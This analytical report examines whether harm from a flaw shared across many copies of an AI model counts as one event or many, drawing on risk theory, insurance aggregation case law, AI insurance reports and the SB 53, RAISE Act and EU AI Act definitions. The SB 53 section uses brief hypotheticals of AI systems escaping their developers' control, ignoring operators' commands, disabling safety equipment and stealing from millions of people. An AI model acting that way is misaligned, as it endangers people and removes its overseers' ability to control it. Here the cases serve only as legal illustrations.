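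Linnerooth-Buyer thinks a dislike of high death tolls is open to a moral objection, because it seems to value people more if they die alongside others. Some critics of disaster aversion say governments should save as many lives as possible. She finds it more defensible to object to risks that people can't control. This could justify extra concern about the chemical even though its victims would die separately.

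The Underground study partly supports her distinction. Jones-Lee and Loomes concluded that people valued safety on the Underground more highly than road safety because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, and that the possibility of large accidents added nothing. However, a later averaging method reduced the ratio between the values for small Underground accidents and road accidents from 1.51 to 1.16, which Jones-Lee and Spackman regard as effectively equal.

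Blame still seems to matter when people think about society as a whole. In a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, people chose between ways of preventing deaths, and the most important factors were the victims' ages, who was to blame and how long the victims suffered (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007, *Valuation of health and safety benefits*). Michael Spackman, who contributed to the report, suggests that the size of an accident may matter more to people as citizens than as users of a service.

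Patients in the hospital case had no say in which model the hospital used, and most of them probably didn't know it existed. That may be a reason to spend more on preventing their deaths. But it applies to each patient whether the flaw kills ten people or 1,000, so it supports a higher value per death rather than an exponent.

### Spreading risk fairly

The decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that disaster aversion conflicts with fairness, because anyone who always prefers to spread risk evenly must also accept a greater chance of many deaths.

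Suppose two people each have an independent 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.2, and there is a 1% chance that both die. If one person instead has a 20% chance and the other has none, the expected number is still 0.2, but they can't both die. The fairer arrangement, in which they share the risk equally, is therefore also the more catastrophic one.

More generally, let D(1) and D(2) stand for how bad one and two deaths are, and let the two people have independent risks p₁ and p₂. The expected harm is

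D(1)(p₁ + p₂) + p₁p₂[D(2) − 2D(1)]

Moving risk from one person to the other leaves the first term unchanged. The product p₁p₂ is largest when the risks are equal, so an even split is better only if the term in square brackets is negative, which means that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. If the weight is the death toll raised to the power *a*, then *a* must be below 1.

Experiments have given conflicting results about which aim people prefer. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each member. The separate risks give a 26% chance of at least two deaths, and 100 of the 118 preferred the certain death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks.

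Keller and Sarin also asked people to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each islander with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to half of them would leave those 50 with a 5% chance and the others with 15%. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses, although that option made very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely. Their choices almost perfectly matched their views about which option was fairer.

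Keeney's proof assumes that one person's death doesn't make another's more likely. Bernard and colleagues point out that this assumption limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes. They extend the result to some correlated risks, where the conflict remains as long as shifting risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one doesn't make the two people's risks less correlated.

With a shared AI flaw, reducing the spread of possible death tolls doesn't have to be unfair. In the earlier comparison between one model used everywhere and 1,000 independent models, each patient had a 0.1% chance of dying either way. Switching to independent models would make an enormous toll much less likely, and the risk would still be shared equally. Limiting the toll conflicts with fairness if the only way to do it is to expose fewer people to more risk. For example, trying a new model at 100 hospitals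 first puts the early risk on their patients alone.

### The trouble with criterion lines

Even a regulator with good reasons for disaster aversion needs a consistent way to apply it. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate a 1997 argument that FN criterion lines do not provide one. A regulator who uses such a line judges a system only by the point where its curve is highest relative to the limit, and can reach inconsistent verdicts when combining two systems.

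Suppose the limit for accidents with *n* or more deaths is 1/*n* per year. One system has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years, and another has an accident that kills 100 once a century. Both are exactly at the limit. If the regulator combines them and doubles the limit to 2/*n*, the combined system should also be exactly at the limit. But accidents with at least ten deaths now happen 0.11 times a year, and the limit is 0.2. The combined system reaches at most 55% of the limit, so someone could add more risk and still pass.

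Evans and Verlander preferred expected disutility, which an assessor calculates by multiplying the frequency of each accident by how bad it is and adding up the results. If each death counts the same, each system scores 1 and the combined system scores 2, which is double the limit for one system. The assessor can also include disaster aversion by giving large accidents a higher disutility.

Both methods add the accident frequencies of the two systems, which assumes that each accident belongs to only one of them. A shared flaw breaks this assumption. Suppose a flaw kills one patient at each of two hospitals once a century, and the assessor squares the number of deaths in each event. If the deaths count separately, each hospital scores 0.01 and the total is 0.02. If they count as one event, the score is 0.01 × 2², or 0.04. Expected disutility therefore still depends on whether the deaths count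 as one event or two, and both hospitals could pass when assessed separately but fail when assessed together.

### Counting indirect harm separately

An assessor can avoid choosing a counting rule by giving each death a weight of 1 and adding any indirect harm separately. Slovic and colleagues recommended modelling the consequences of accidents this way. For example, suppose an explosion kills 1,000 people in one town, and the damage to local services causes another 200 deaths. Suppose also that if the hospital flaw became public, hospitals would abandon other, sound models and 150 more patients would die as a result.

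| Event | Immediate deaths weighted at a = 1.2, grouped by time and place | Immediate deaths weighted at a = 1.2, grouped by cause | All deaths counted once, including indirect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in one town | about 3,980 | about 3,980 | 1,200 |
| Hospital flaw, never discovered | 1,000 | about 3,980 | 1,000 |
| Hospital flaw, discovered | 1,000 | about 3,980 | 1,150 |

The separate count distinguishes a flaw that stays hidden from one that causes a public crisis, which neither way of grouping the deaths does. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether the hospital deaths were one event.

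Its weakness is that indirect harm is hard to predict, especially damage to politics or public trust. An assessor who leaves this harm out because the evidence is poor in effect values it at zero. An exponent slightly above 1 could roughly account for harm that nobody can estimate.

But the exponent then implies a particular amount of indirect harm, which assessors can check. With an exponent of 1.2, an event that kills 1,000 people counts as if it had caused almost 3,000 further deaths. An exponent of about 1.03 would cover the 200 indirect deaths after the explosion, and about 1.02 would cover the 150 after the discovery of the hospital flaw. If nobody ever connected the hospital deaths and they had no wider effects, the right exponent would be 1.

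## How do insurers and courts decide whether many losses are one?

Insurers and courts decide mainly by reading the contract, so the same losses can be one event under one policy and many under another. The contract's aggregation clause sets out when several losses count as one. Insurers need this clause because most policies apply a deductible (the part the customer pays) and a limit (the most the insurer will pay) to each loss. *Reinsurance and the Law of Aggregation* points out that nobody can tell whether a loss has passed either amount without first knowing what counts as one loss.

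### What grouping does to a payout

Suppose an AI developer has a liability policy with a $100,000 deductible and a $10 million limit per occurrence, and no annual limit. "Occurrence" is the usual term in US policies for one insured event.

| Claims | Total harm | Payout if each claim is an occurrence | Payout if all are one occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 claims of $50,000 | $500 million | Nothing | $10 million |
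| 100 claims of $2 million | $200 million | $190 million | $10 million |

Each small claim is below the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing unless the claims are added together. The insurer pays $1.9 million on each large claim if they are counted separately, but if they are grouped, they quickly reach the limit. The developer would therefore want the small claims grouped and the large ones counted separately, while the insurer would want the reverse.

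If n equal claims total well above the limit, grouping them helps the developer only if each claim is smaller than $100,000 + $10 million/n, which is $110,000 for 1,000 claims. A claim for a patient's death could easily be larger, so the developer of the hospital model would probably argue for 1,000 occurrences and its insurer for one.

A deductible works like an exponent above 1. With a $100,000 deductible, an insurer pays nothing for two separate losses of $100,000 but pays $100,000 for one loss of $200,000. A limit has the opposite effect. If the same policy has a $10 million limit, the insurer pays $20 million for two separate losses of $10.1 million but only $10 million for one loss of $20.2 million. The policy can therefore pay more for one large event at one scale and more for separate small events at another. Its payouts are a poor guide to the severity of the harm, which is $500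 million in the first row of the table regardless of who pays.

Many policies also limit the total the insurer pays in a year, which reduces the amount in dispute. With a yearly limit of $20 million, the insurer would pay $20 million instead of $190 million if the 100 large claims were counted separately.

### Events and causes in English law

English insurance contracts mostly group losses either by event or by originating cause. The leading case on the difference is *Axa Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field* (1996), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. It arose from heavy losses at Lloyd's of London on reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Investors successfully sued over the negligence of three underwriters, the people who decide which risks to accept. An insurer that had covered some of the resulting liability then claimed on its own reinsurance.

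The original policy grouped losses by "one originating cause", while the reinsurance grouped them by "one event", according to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq. The lower courts thought both wordings grouped the losses in the same way, but the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Mustill wrote that an event occurs at a particular time and place and "in a particular way". A cause can be less specific, such as a continuing situation or something that failed to happen.

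The difference can leave an insurer unable to recover what it paid. Suppose the hospital developer's insurer treats 1,000 deaths as having one originating cause and pays $10 million. Its reinsurer covers whatever exceeds $2 million per event. If each death counts as a separate event, the insurer has paid an average of $10,000 per event and recovers nothing.

The slow-pulse flaw looks much more like a cause than an event. It was in the model all year, whereas each death happened on a particular day in a particular hospital. A lawyer could reply that releasing the model was itself an event, since it happened at a particular time and in a particular way. That argument would be stronger if one faulty update had made a working model dangerous.

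An earlier case, *Caudle v Sharp*, shows why the argument might fail. An underwriter named Outhwaite agreed to 32 reinsurance contracts without properly researching the danger of asbestos claims. Arbitrators decided that this failure was one event that caused all the losses, and a High Court judge agreed. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 1995, ruling that his ignorance was not an event and that he had made a separate mistake each time he accepted a contract. The hospital model has a similar gap in what it learned, and it makes a separate mistake with each patient.

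Policy wording that groups losses by cause can also separate them. In litigation that preceded *Axa v Field*, Mr Justice Phillips found three originating causes behind the three underwriters' losses, because each underwriter had acted on his own misunderstanding, even if all three had misunderstood the same thing. By analogy, if three companies independently built models that misread a slow pulse, there would be three causes, however strongly the models' errors were correlated. But a court could compare copies of one company's model to one underwriter who makes the same mistake 1,000 times, since the copies all have the same weights.

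### The four unities

When a contract groups losses by event, English judges often ask how closely the losses match in time, place, cause and, if people caused them, intent. Lawyers call these the unities. Another Mondaq commentary covers a Court of Appeal decision about aircraft lost after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Iraqi forces had seized 15 Kuwait Airways planes at the airport. A British Airways plane stayed on the ground there until the fighting destroyed it months later. The courts treated the loss of the Kuwaiti planes as one event and refused to add the British one. Lord Justice Rix said that a loss "arising from" an event needs a relatively strong link to it, so it wasn't enough that the invasion had trapped all the planes.

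The unities give different answers for two AI failures that reach the same 1,000 hospitals:

| Unity | Slow-pulse flaw | Update that crashes every copy overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Deaths spread over a year | One night |
| Place | 1,000 hospitals | 1,000 hospitals |
| Cause | One flaw, with a separate trigger for each patient | One update |
| Intent or human decisions | Many separate decisions by nurses and doctors | One decision to release the update |

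There is a good case for treating the crash as one event, even though the hospitals are far apart. The deaths from the slow-pulse flaw have only their cause in common, and a judge could dispute even that by pointing to 1,000 separate triggers. There is no formula for weighing the unities against each other, so lawyers could still disagree about a flaw that killed all its victims within, say, two weeks.

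### How far back can a cause reach?

Policies that group losses by cause let courts look much further back for a common origin than policies that group them by event. CMS's *Reinsurance* describes a case in which thieves and vandals damaged stored equipment over 18 months. The policy grouped losses by "one source or original cause", and the Court of Appeal treated the losses as one because the site had lacked adequate security throughout. A policy that grouped losses by "any one event" would have separated each act, because the thieves and vandals were probably acting independently.

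In another case, Countrywide, the policy had a limit of £1 million for any one claim, and the possible common cause was a lack of proper training. Devereux Chambers quotes the judge's distinction that an event is what happened, while a cause is why it happened. By that distinction, the flaw in the model is a cause rather than an event, because it helps explain why the hospital patients died.

The closest medical comparison is probably Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon at Spire Healthcare hospitals. MacKenzie (2022) reports in *Spire Healthcare Ltd v Royal and Sun Alliance Insurance Ltd* that he harmed hundreds of patients over 14 years. The claims fell into two groups, one for incomplete mastectomies and one for unnecessary operations. The first judge found a common cause within each group but not between them. Browne Jacobson attributes this to the judge searching too narrowly for what united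 the claims.

The Court of Appeal decided in 2022 that all the claims had one cause. It accepted several possible unifying factors, including Paterson himself, his dishonesty and his disregard for his patients' welfare. JD Supra reports that the decision cut the most Spire could recover from £20 million to £10 million.

If a court treated an AI model like Paterson, it might find that even different flaws in the same model had one cause. Suppose the hospital model misreads a slow pulse in heart patients and misreads blood tests in patients with kidney disease. An engineer would record two flaws, but if the developer had skipped the same safety checks for both, its insurer could argue that careless testing was the single cause. The comparison is imperfect because the judges relied partly on Paterson's dishonesty, and a model's two flaws might not come from misconduct.

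A search this wide has no obvious stopping point, since one could trace the two flaws to the training data, the manager who approved it or the company's shortage of money. Nuclear analysts face the same problem when they look for a shared cause, but they also require a coupling factor and failures close together in time. Cause wording has no such time limit unless the contract adds one.

### Causes and effects in the United States

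US courts most often count the causes of the harm. Fewer count its effects, treating each injury as a separate occurrence. If one explosion injures four people, the cause test gives one occurrence and the effect test gives four. The effect test would give 1,000 occurrences for the hospital deaths, even if everyone agreed that one flaw caused them all.

The cause test can also treat harms that happen close together in time as separate occurrences. PropertyCasualty360's *Was WTC Loss Just One Occurrence?* (2002) describes a case in which someone fired three shotgun blasts in less than two minutes. The insurer wanted to count one occurrence, but the court counted three because each blast was a separate cause. By that reasoning, each wrong score from the hospital model could be a separate cause.

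Courts have also disagreed about defective products. In *Maurice Pincoffs v St Paul* (1971), an importer had sold contaminated birdseed to eight dealers, whose customers' birds then died. A federal appeals court counted eight occurrences, one for each sale to a dealer. In *Champion International v Continental Casualty* (1976), another federal appeals court counted only one occurrence, although manufacturers had fitted defective panels in 1,400 vehicles and boats.

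Counting by sale would give odd results for AI. If the developer sold its model separately to 1,000 hospitals, there would be 1,000 occurrences. If it sold the model to 100 chains that ran those hospitals, there would be 100. If a national health service bought the model for all of them, there would be one, although the patients and the flaw would be the same in each case.

### One attack, counted both ways

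The best-known dispute about the number of occurrences followed the destruction of the World Trade Center in 2001. Silverstein Properties had leased the site for 99 years that spring. Its policies, from many insurers, provided a total of $3.5 billion per occurrence, according to another Mondaq commentary. Two planes had hit the two towers less than 20 minutes apart. If the attacks counted as two occurrences, the insurers could owe up to $7 billion.

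Only one insurer had issued a final policy when the attack happened, according to Robins Kaplan, so the parties had to argue about which draft wording each insurer had accepted. Silverstein's broker, Willis, had circulated the WilProp form. CaseBriefsCo's *World Trade Center Properties, L.L.C. v. The Travelers Indemnity Company* quotes the form as grouping all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes", whatever the time or area involved. The insurer Travelers had sent its own form, which didn't define "occurrence".

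Willis had designed its definition to help the customer. If a series of related events damaged the buildings, Silverstein would pay one deductible instead of several. But the attack caused so much damage that the limit mattered more than the deductible, so the wording favoured the insurers.

Juries decided that most of the insurers had accepted the WilProp form, which made the attack one occurrence for them. For a minority of insurers, the attack counted as two occurrences, which added more than $1 billion in possible cover. Cozen O'Connor's *Insurance Coverage Observer* (2007) reports that a federal appeals court upheld both sets of verdicts in October 2006. The remaining insurers settled for $2 billion in 2007, according to BLG (2007).

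In these verdicts, the number of occurrences depended on what the parties had agreed before the attack, and it determined how much each insurer owed. Nobody took a count of two to mean that the attack was worse. A risk assessor deciding how to count losses has no such agreement to consult.

Under the WilProp definition, the hospital deaths would almost certainly be one occurrence, because the definition applies regardless of when or where the losses happen. Its phrase "series of similar causes" might even cover similar flaws in three companies' models, which would count separately under Mr Justice Phillips's reasoning.

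### Batch clauses and model versions

Companies that make drugs, medical devices and other mass-produced goods can avoid some of these arguments with a batch clause, which treats all claims from the same defect or production batch as one claim. The clause often dates that claim to when the first customer complained or suffered harm, so later claims fall under the same year's policy.

A defect and a batch can be the same thing if a factory contaminates one vat of medicine. They come apart for software that changes every month. Suppose the hospital developer releases 12 versions of its model in a year, each with the slow-pulse flaw, and the family of each of the 1,000 patients wins $1 million. With the same deductible and limit as before, and no yearly limit, the payout would be as follows:

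| What counts as one occurrence | Number | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Each death | 1,000 | $900 million |
| Each version of the model | 12 | $120 million |
| The flaw, across all versions | 1 | $10 million |

The payout also depends on how the policy dates claims. If the deaths run from July to June and the policies follow the calendar year, the developer might argue that it can use both years' limits and recover $20 million. A batch clause that gives every claim the date of the first would put them all in the first year and cut the payout to $10 million.

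A batch is even harder to define when the developer adjusts its model for each customer. All 1,000 versions might have different weights but still misread a slow pulse because they came from the same base model. A clause that defines a batch by identical products could treat the resulting losses as separate, while one that defines it by a common defect would group them. To apply the common-defect clause, someone would have to show that the versions failed for the same reason, perhaps by running them on the same patient records.

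### One faulty update and many policies

Most of these cases involve one policyholder facing many claims, but a shared flaw can also harm many organisations that each have their own policy. If 1,000 hospitals each make one claim to their own insurers, no single policy has multiple claims to group. Each hospital pays its own deductible and has its own limit. Whether the losses count as one matters again when an insurer that covers many of the hospitals claims on its reinsurance.

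A failure in July 2024 that didn't involve AI is a useful test case. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries lost the use of their computers on the same day.

Suppose one insurer covered 500 of the affected companies and paid each $200,000, or $100 million in total. Its reinsurance covers losses above $20 million per event. The insurer recovers $80 million if the outage was one event, but nothing if each company's outage was a separate event, because each loss is far below $20 million. The outage should pass Lord Mustill's test, since one company released one update at a particular time. The unities of time and cause were unusually strong, although the devices were all over the world.

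If the same insurer covers 500 hospitals that use the slow-pulse model and pays each $200,000 for one death during the year, the total is again $100 million, with one technical cause. But the insurer would probably recover nothing under event wording, while it could recover $80 million under cause wording.

Some reinsurance contracts for natural disasters have an hours clause, which groups losses from one storm only if they fall within a set period, such as 72 hours. The first day of the CrowdStrike outage would fit within that period. If the 500 hospital deaths were spread evenly over a year, only about four would fall in any 72 hours, at a cost of about $820,000. An hours clause suits short-lived hazards, but a flawed model can remain in use for as long as nobody notices the flaw.

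The outage was also easy to recognise, since the computers stopped working. The hospital insurers, by contrast, might settle hundreds of claims for missed infections before anyone suspected the model. If an investigator later traced the deaths to it, an insurer with cause wording might reopen its accounts and claim $80 million from its reinsurer, even though the losses themselves had not changed.

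### How insurers treat AI now

Insurers increasingly treat shared flaws as a separate problem from ordinary AI mistakes. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, based on 50 interviews that the university's researchers conducted between July and September. The report distinguishes two ways losses can spread. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because their data, design or decision logic is similar, even if they share no provider. According to the university's *AI Resilience* (2026), the result could be failures that spread across entire industries.

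Losses from concentration are easier to group under an aggregation clause because there is one provider to name as the source. Correlated failures are more like the mistake that the three underwriters each made independently. If each vendor had built its own flawed model, an insurer could face similar claims from hundreds of customers and still be unable to group them.

The report also sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The hospital examples below are illustrations.

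| Zone | Type of loss | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited and understandable, so existing insurance could in principle cover it | One hospital sets the alert level wrongly |
| 2 | An identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once | Investigators find the slow-pulse flaw in every copy |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, or unclear responsibility | Patients die after low scores, but nobody knows whether the model or the staff were at fault |
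| 4 | Systemic losses whose scale and causes are very hard to determine in advance | Several vendors' models fail together in a way nobody expected |

Zurich notes that a risk can move between zones. The slow-pulse flaw might start in zone 3 and move to zone 2 once an investigator explained it. The explanation would make the losses easier to understand but also reveal how many hospitals they affected.

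The study is evidence of what insurers worry about. It doesn't measure how often such failures happen or how much they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. Of the 50 people interviewed, 36 were Zurich executives, who may share assumptions about which risks matter. Zurich's earlier article, *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* (2026), listed correlated failures and dependence on a few providers among the hardest AI risks to measure.

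Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* also lists greater correlation as one of the ways AI can strain the design of policies. A report by the broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla, which Asia Insurance Review covered, concludes that loss histories become unreliable for systemic AI risk. A customer's clean record may mean only that nothing has yet triggered a flaw its AI shares with other customers' systems.

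The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry research body, found that losses from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, are more correlated than traditional losses and can spread quickly between policyholders. It considers narrower systems, such as those that classify or predict, relatively insurable because they work within defined limits. The hospital case is a reason to doubt that defined limits are enough, because a model that produces only a risk score can still have the same flaw in 1,000 hospitals.

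More than 90% of the businesses in a Geneva Association survey thought they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. If insurers meet this demand by selling many policies to users of the same model, they will add to the exposure that makes the risk hard to insure.

### Exclusions and the missing definition of an AI event

Insurers can avoid the counting problem by refusing to cover AI losses. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers' public materials addressed a threat, insurers offered cover in 52.7% of cases, excluded it in 19.7%, and left their position unclear in the rest. These figures describe what insurers advertise, so they can't show which claims would succeed under the contracts.

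Since January 2026, US insurers that use Verisk's standard forms have been able to add an exclusion for harm arising out of generative AI. That exclusion might not apply to the hospital model, which predicts a patient's condition and doesn't generate text or images. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to 39 of the 55 threats in the study. But Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI, without adding exclusions.

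The insurance market has no accepted definition of an AI event that would settle whether 1,000 covered losses count as one event. Exclusions only determine whether a loss is covered.

Leung and colleagues consider this gap most serious for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. Of the insurance products they studied, none publicly offered cover for the combined losses that many policyholders could suffer if one such model failed. They argue that these losses would not be independent, and that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

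They also argue that the maximum loss has no fixed bound, because the number of users keeps growing. That overstates the risk to any single insurer, whose losses can't exceed the combined limits of the policies it has sold, plus any legal costs it has agreed to pay on top. But a shared flaw could make the insurer pay an unusually large part of that total at once.

Munich Re, whose researchers ran some of the correlated-error tests described earlier, limits its exposure through the terms of its aiSure product, which backs a developer's promise to customers about how well an AI system will perform. Leung and colleagues note that each guarantee has its own limit, and that regular reporting could reveal several systems getting worse at the same time. The limits cap how much Munich Re can lose on each guarantee, but losses on different guarantees can still be correlated.

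For larger losses, insurers could form a pool or pay investors to take on the risk through a catastrophe bond, in which the investors lose money if a defined disaster happens. A hurricane bond can use measured wind speeds as its trigger, but Leung and colleagues found no equivalent for AI. They list possible triggers such as a provider's outage, the withdrawal of a model, or total claims above a threshold.

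An outage trigger would work for a failure like CrowdStrike's, but it would miss the slow-pulse flaw, because the hospital model never stopped running. A withdrawal trigger would depend on when the developer withdrew the model, so a developer that denied the problem for a year could delay the payout. A claims threshold would come closest to measuring the harm, but only if somebody had connected each claim to the model.

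## How do AI laws and official definitions treat scattered harm?

The main US state laws on AI safety set their casualty thresholds for a single incident and have no rule for adding related incidents together. The European Union's AI Act treats even one death as a serious incident, but it has no general rule for counting deaths with a shared cause together. These laws determine which risks AI developers must assess and which failures they must report, but unlike an insurance contract, they don't determine who pays.

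### What is a catastrophic risk in California?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk".

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The definition then adds "arising from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

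1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold gives deaths and serious injuries the same weight, so a single incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody is large enough to count. Britain's railways count a serious injury as a tenth of a death, which would make the same incident equal to 5.1 deaths.

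### Does "single incident" apply to the deaths?

In SB 53, no comma separates "property" from "arising from a single incident". Someone could therefore argue that the phrase limits only the property damage, and that the law covers any foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths, however scattered.

California courts apply the last antecedent rule to sentences like this, under which a qualifying phrase applies only to the words immediately before it. Chief Justice Bird (1982) used the rule in *White v. County of Sacramento*, a case about a deputy sheriff whose department had moved him to a lower-paid job for poor performance. The law let officers appeal against punitive actions, and its list of these ended with "written reprimand, or transfer for purposes of punishment". The county argued that "for purposes of punishment" limited the whole list, so a pay cut for poor performance didn't qualify.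 The court held that the phrase limited only "transfer". A comma before the phrase would have been evidence of a wider meaning, but there was none.

Under this rule alone, the single-incident requirement in SB 53 would apply only to property. But Bird also described two exceptions. A phrase applies to the whole list if it suits the earlier items as well as it suits the last one, or if the meaning of the whole law requires it.

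Both exceptions probably apply here. Deaths can arise from an incident as naturally as property damage can. The phrase also includes the list of conduct, so if the phrase applied only to property, murder and assault would count only when they caused more than $1 billion in damage. The list also wouldn't limit which deaths count, so developers would have to assess every foreseeable way their models might contribute to more than 50 deaths, including ordinary car crashes. That would be a strange result for a law whose opening findings give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk.

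A court would therefore most likely apply "single incident" to deaths and property alike.

### One flaw at 60 sites

SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths from a single incident, but the law doesn't define "incident". Suppose a frontier model runs machinery at 60 factories, and a shared flaw makes it ignore the operators' commands and kill one worker at each. The total is above 50, but it's unclear whether the deaths arise from a single incident.

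SB 53 can cover scattered deaths if they come from one act, because its definition ties the incident to what the model does and only requires that the deaths result from it. If the model escapes its developer's control once and then disables the safety equipment in all 60 factories, there is a good case for counting one incident, even if some workers die weeks later. If the model helps someone make a biological weapon and one release kills 60 people in 60 towns, the distance between the victims shouldn't matter.

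The flaw is harder to fit into the definition if each factory's copy fails on a different day, when it meets the trigger. The developer would argue that there were 60 incidents. A state lawyer could reply that the definition refers to "a frontier model" and that all 60 factories ran the same one, but that doesn't prove there was only one incident. Insurance disputes over what counts as one event suggest that judges could disagree about this too.

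The bill's history favours the developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives an earlier definition that covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version halved the threshold but dropped "scheme" and "course of conduct". The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. A court could infer that legislators no longer wanted to cover a series of separate acts.

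One change broadens what the law covers, and the other narrows it. An attack that kills 60 people at once was too small for the July version but is large enough for the final one. The July version would have covered a model that killed 120 people one by one as part of a single scheme, but the final version may not.

The same question arises for money. Suppose a model that nobody is supervising steals $1,000 from each of two million people. Theft is on the list, and the $2 billion total exceeds the $1 billion threshold, so whether the risk is catastrophic depends only on whether this counts as one theft or two million.

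### Reports of smaller incidents

SB 53 also requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is one kind of critical safety incident, and the threshold of 50 applies to it again. But losing control of a frontier model also counts if it causes even one death or injury, so each of the 60 factory deaths might be reportable on its own.

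The state could then receive 60 reports without anyone having a duty to add them up. The reporting system must collect the incident's date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. These details suit a single-day accident better than a flaw that has been killing people for months, although a developer can amend a report when it learns more. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where the state's emergency services office takes reports, has no category for a group of related incidents.

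From January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report that combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. A pattern might become visible there, but the law would still treat 60 small incidents as separate incidents.

### Why bad medical advice falls outside

Even without the words "single incident", SB 53 would not cover the hospital case. The hospital model only scores patients, so it isn't general-purpose. And because nurses and doctors make the decisions, it would be hard to argue that there was no meaningful human oversight.

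For a closer test, suppose a chatbot built on a frontier model tells heart patients who feel ill that a slow pulse makes a serious infection unlikely, and 1,000 of them stay at home and die. The chatbot hasn't helped anyone build a weapon, attacked a computer or escaped anyone's control. Its careless mistake wouldn't count as murder either, because murder in California requires malice. The 1,000 deaths would fall outside the definition even if they all happened on the same night.

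The single-incident requirement therefore explains only part of the gap. Removing it would bring in repeated thefts and cyberattacks, but the list of conduct would still exclude most accidental harm.

### Wider definitions that didn't last

California's legislature had earlier passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) records that one draft covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The harm had to reach $500 million or "mass casualties", a term with no numerical threshold.

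The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), referred instead to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". It also covered mass casualties from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This provision didn't specify that the casualties had to come from a single incident. Another category covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

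The chatbot deaths would have had a better chance of qualifying under this bill. A prosecutor might argue that the advice would have been grossly negligent coming from a human, or the state might argue that 1,000 deaths were as grave as the other harms on the list. But the bill had no rule about how close together the deaths had to be or what had to connect them, so developers would have had to guess which deaths counted together.

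New York's law changed in much the same way as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer caused or materially enabled by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm had to come through a weapon or through conduct that would be a crime, including a crime of gross negligence. The definition didn't require a single incident, so the state could have added up all the qualifying harm from one model's release.

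The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), replaces "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The new definition covers harm to more than 50 people, requires a single incident and lists the same conduct. New York kept a reporting deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

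Legislators in both states lowered the required number of victims and narrowed how they are counted. The second change matters more for a shared flaw that harms people one at a time, because an accident with one victim can't reach even the lower number.

### One death is enough in Europe

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including a person's death or serious harm to health, property, or the environment. Under this definition, which has no casualty threshold, the hospital flaw caused 1,000 serious incidents.

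A low threshold makes it less important to add up deaths, since each one already counts, but it doesn't help with harms that are too small to count separately. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise both the EU's act and SB 53 for assessing incidents one by one. Their main example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. They rate a single image at 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the millions of images together at 4 or 5.

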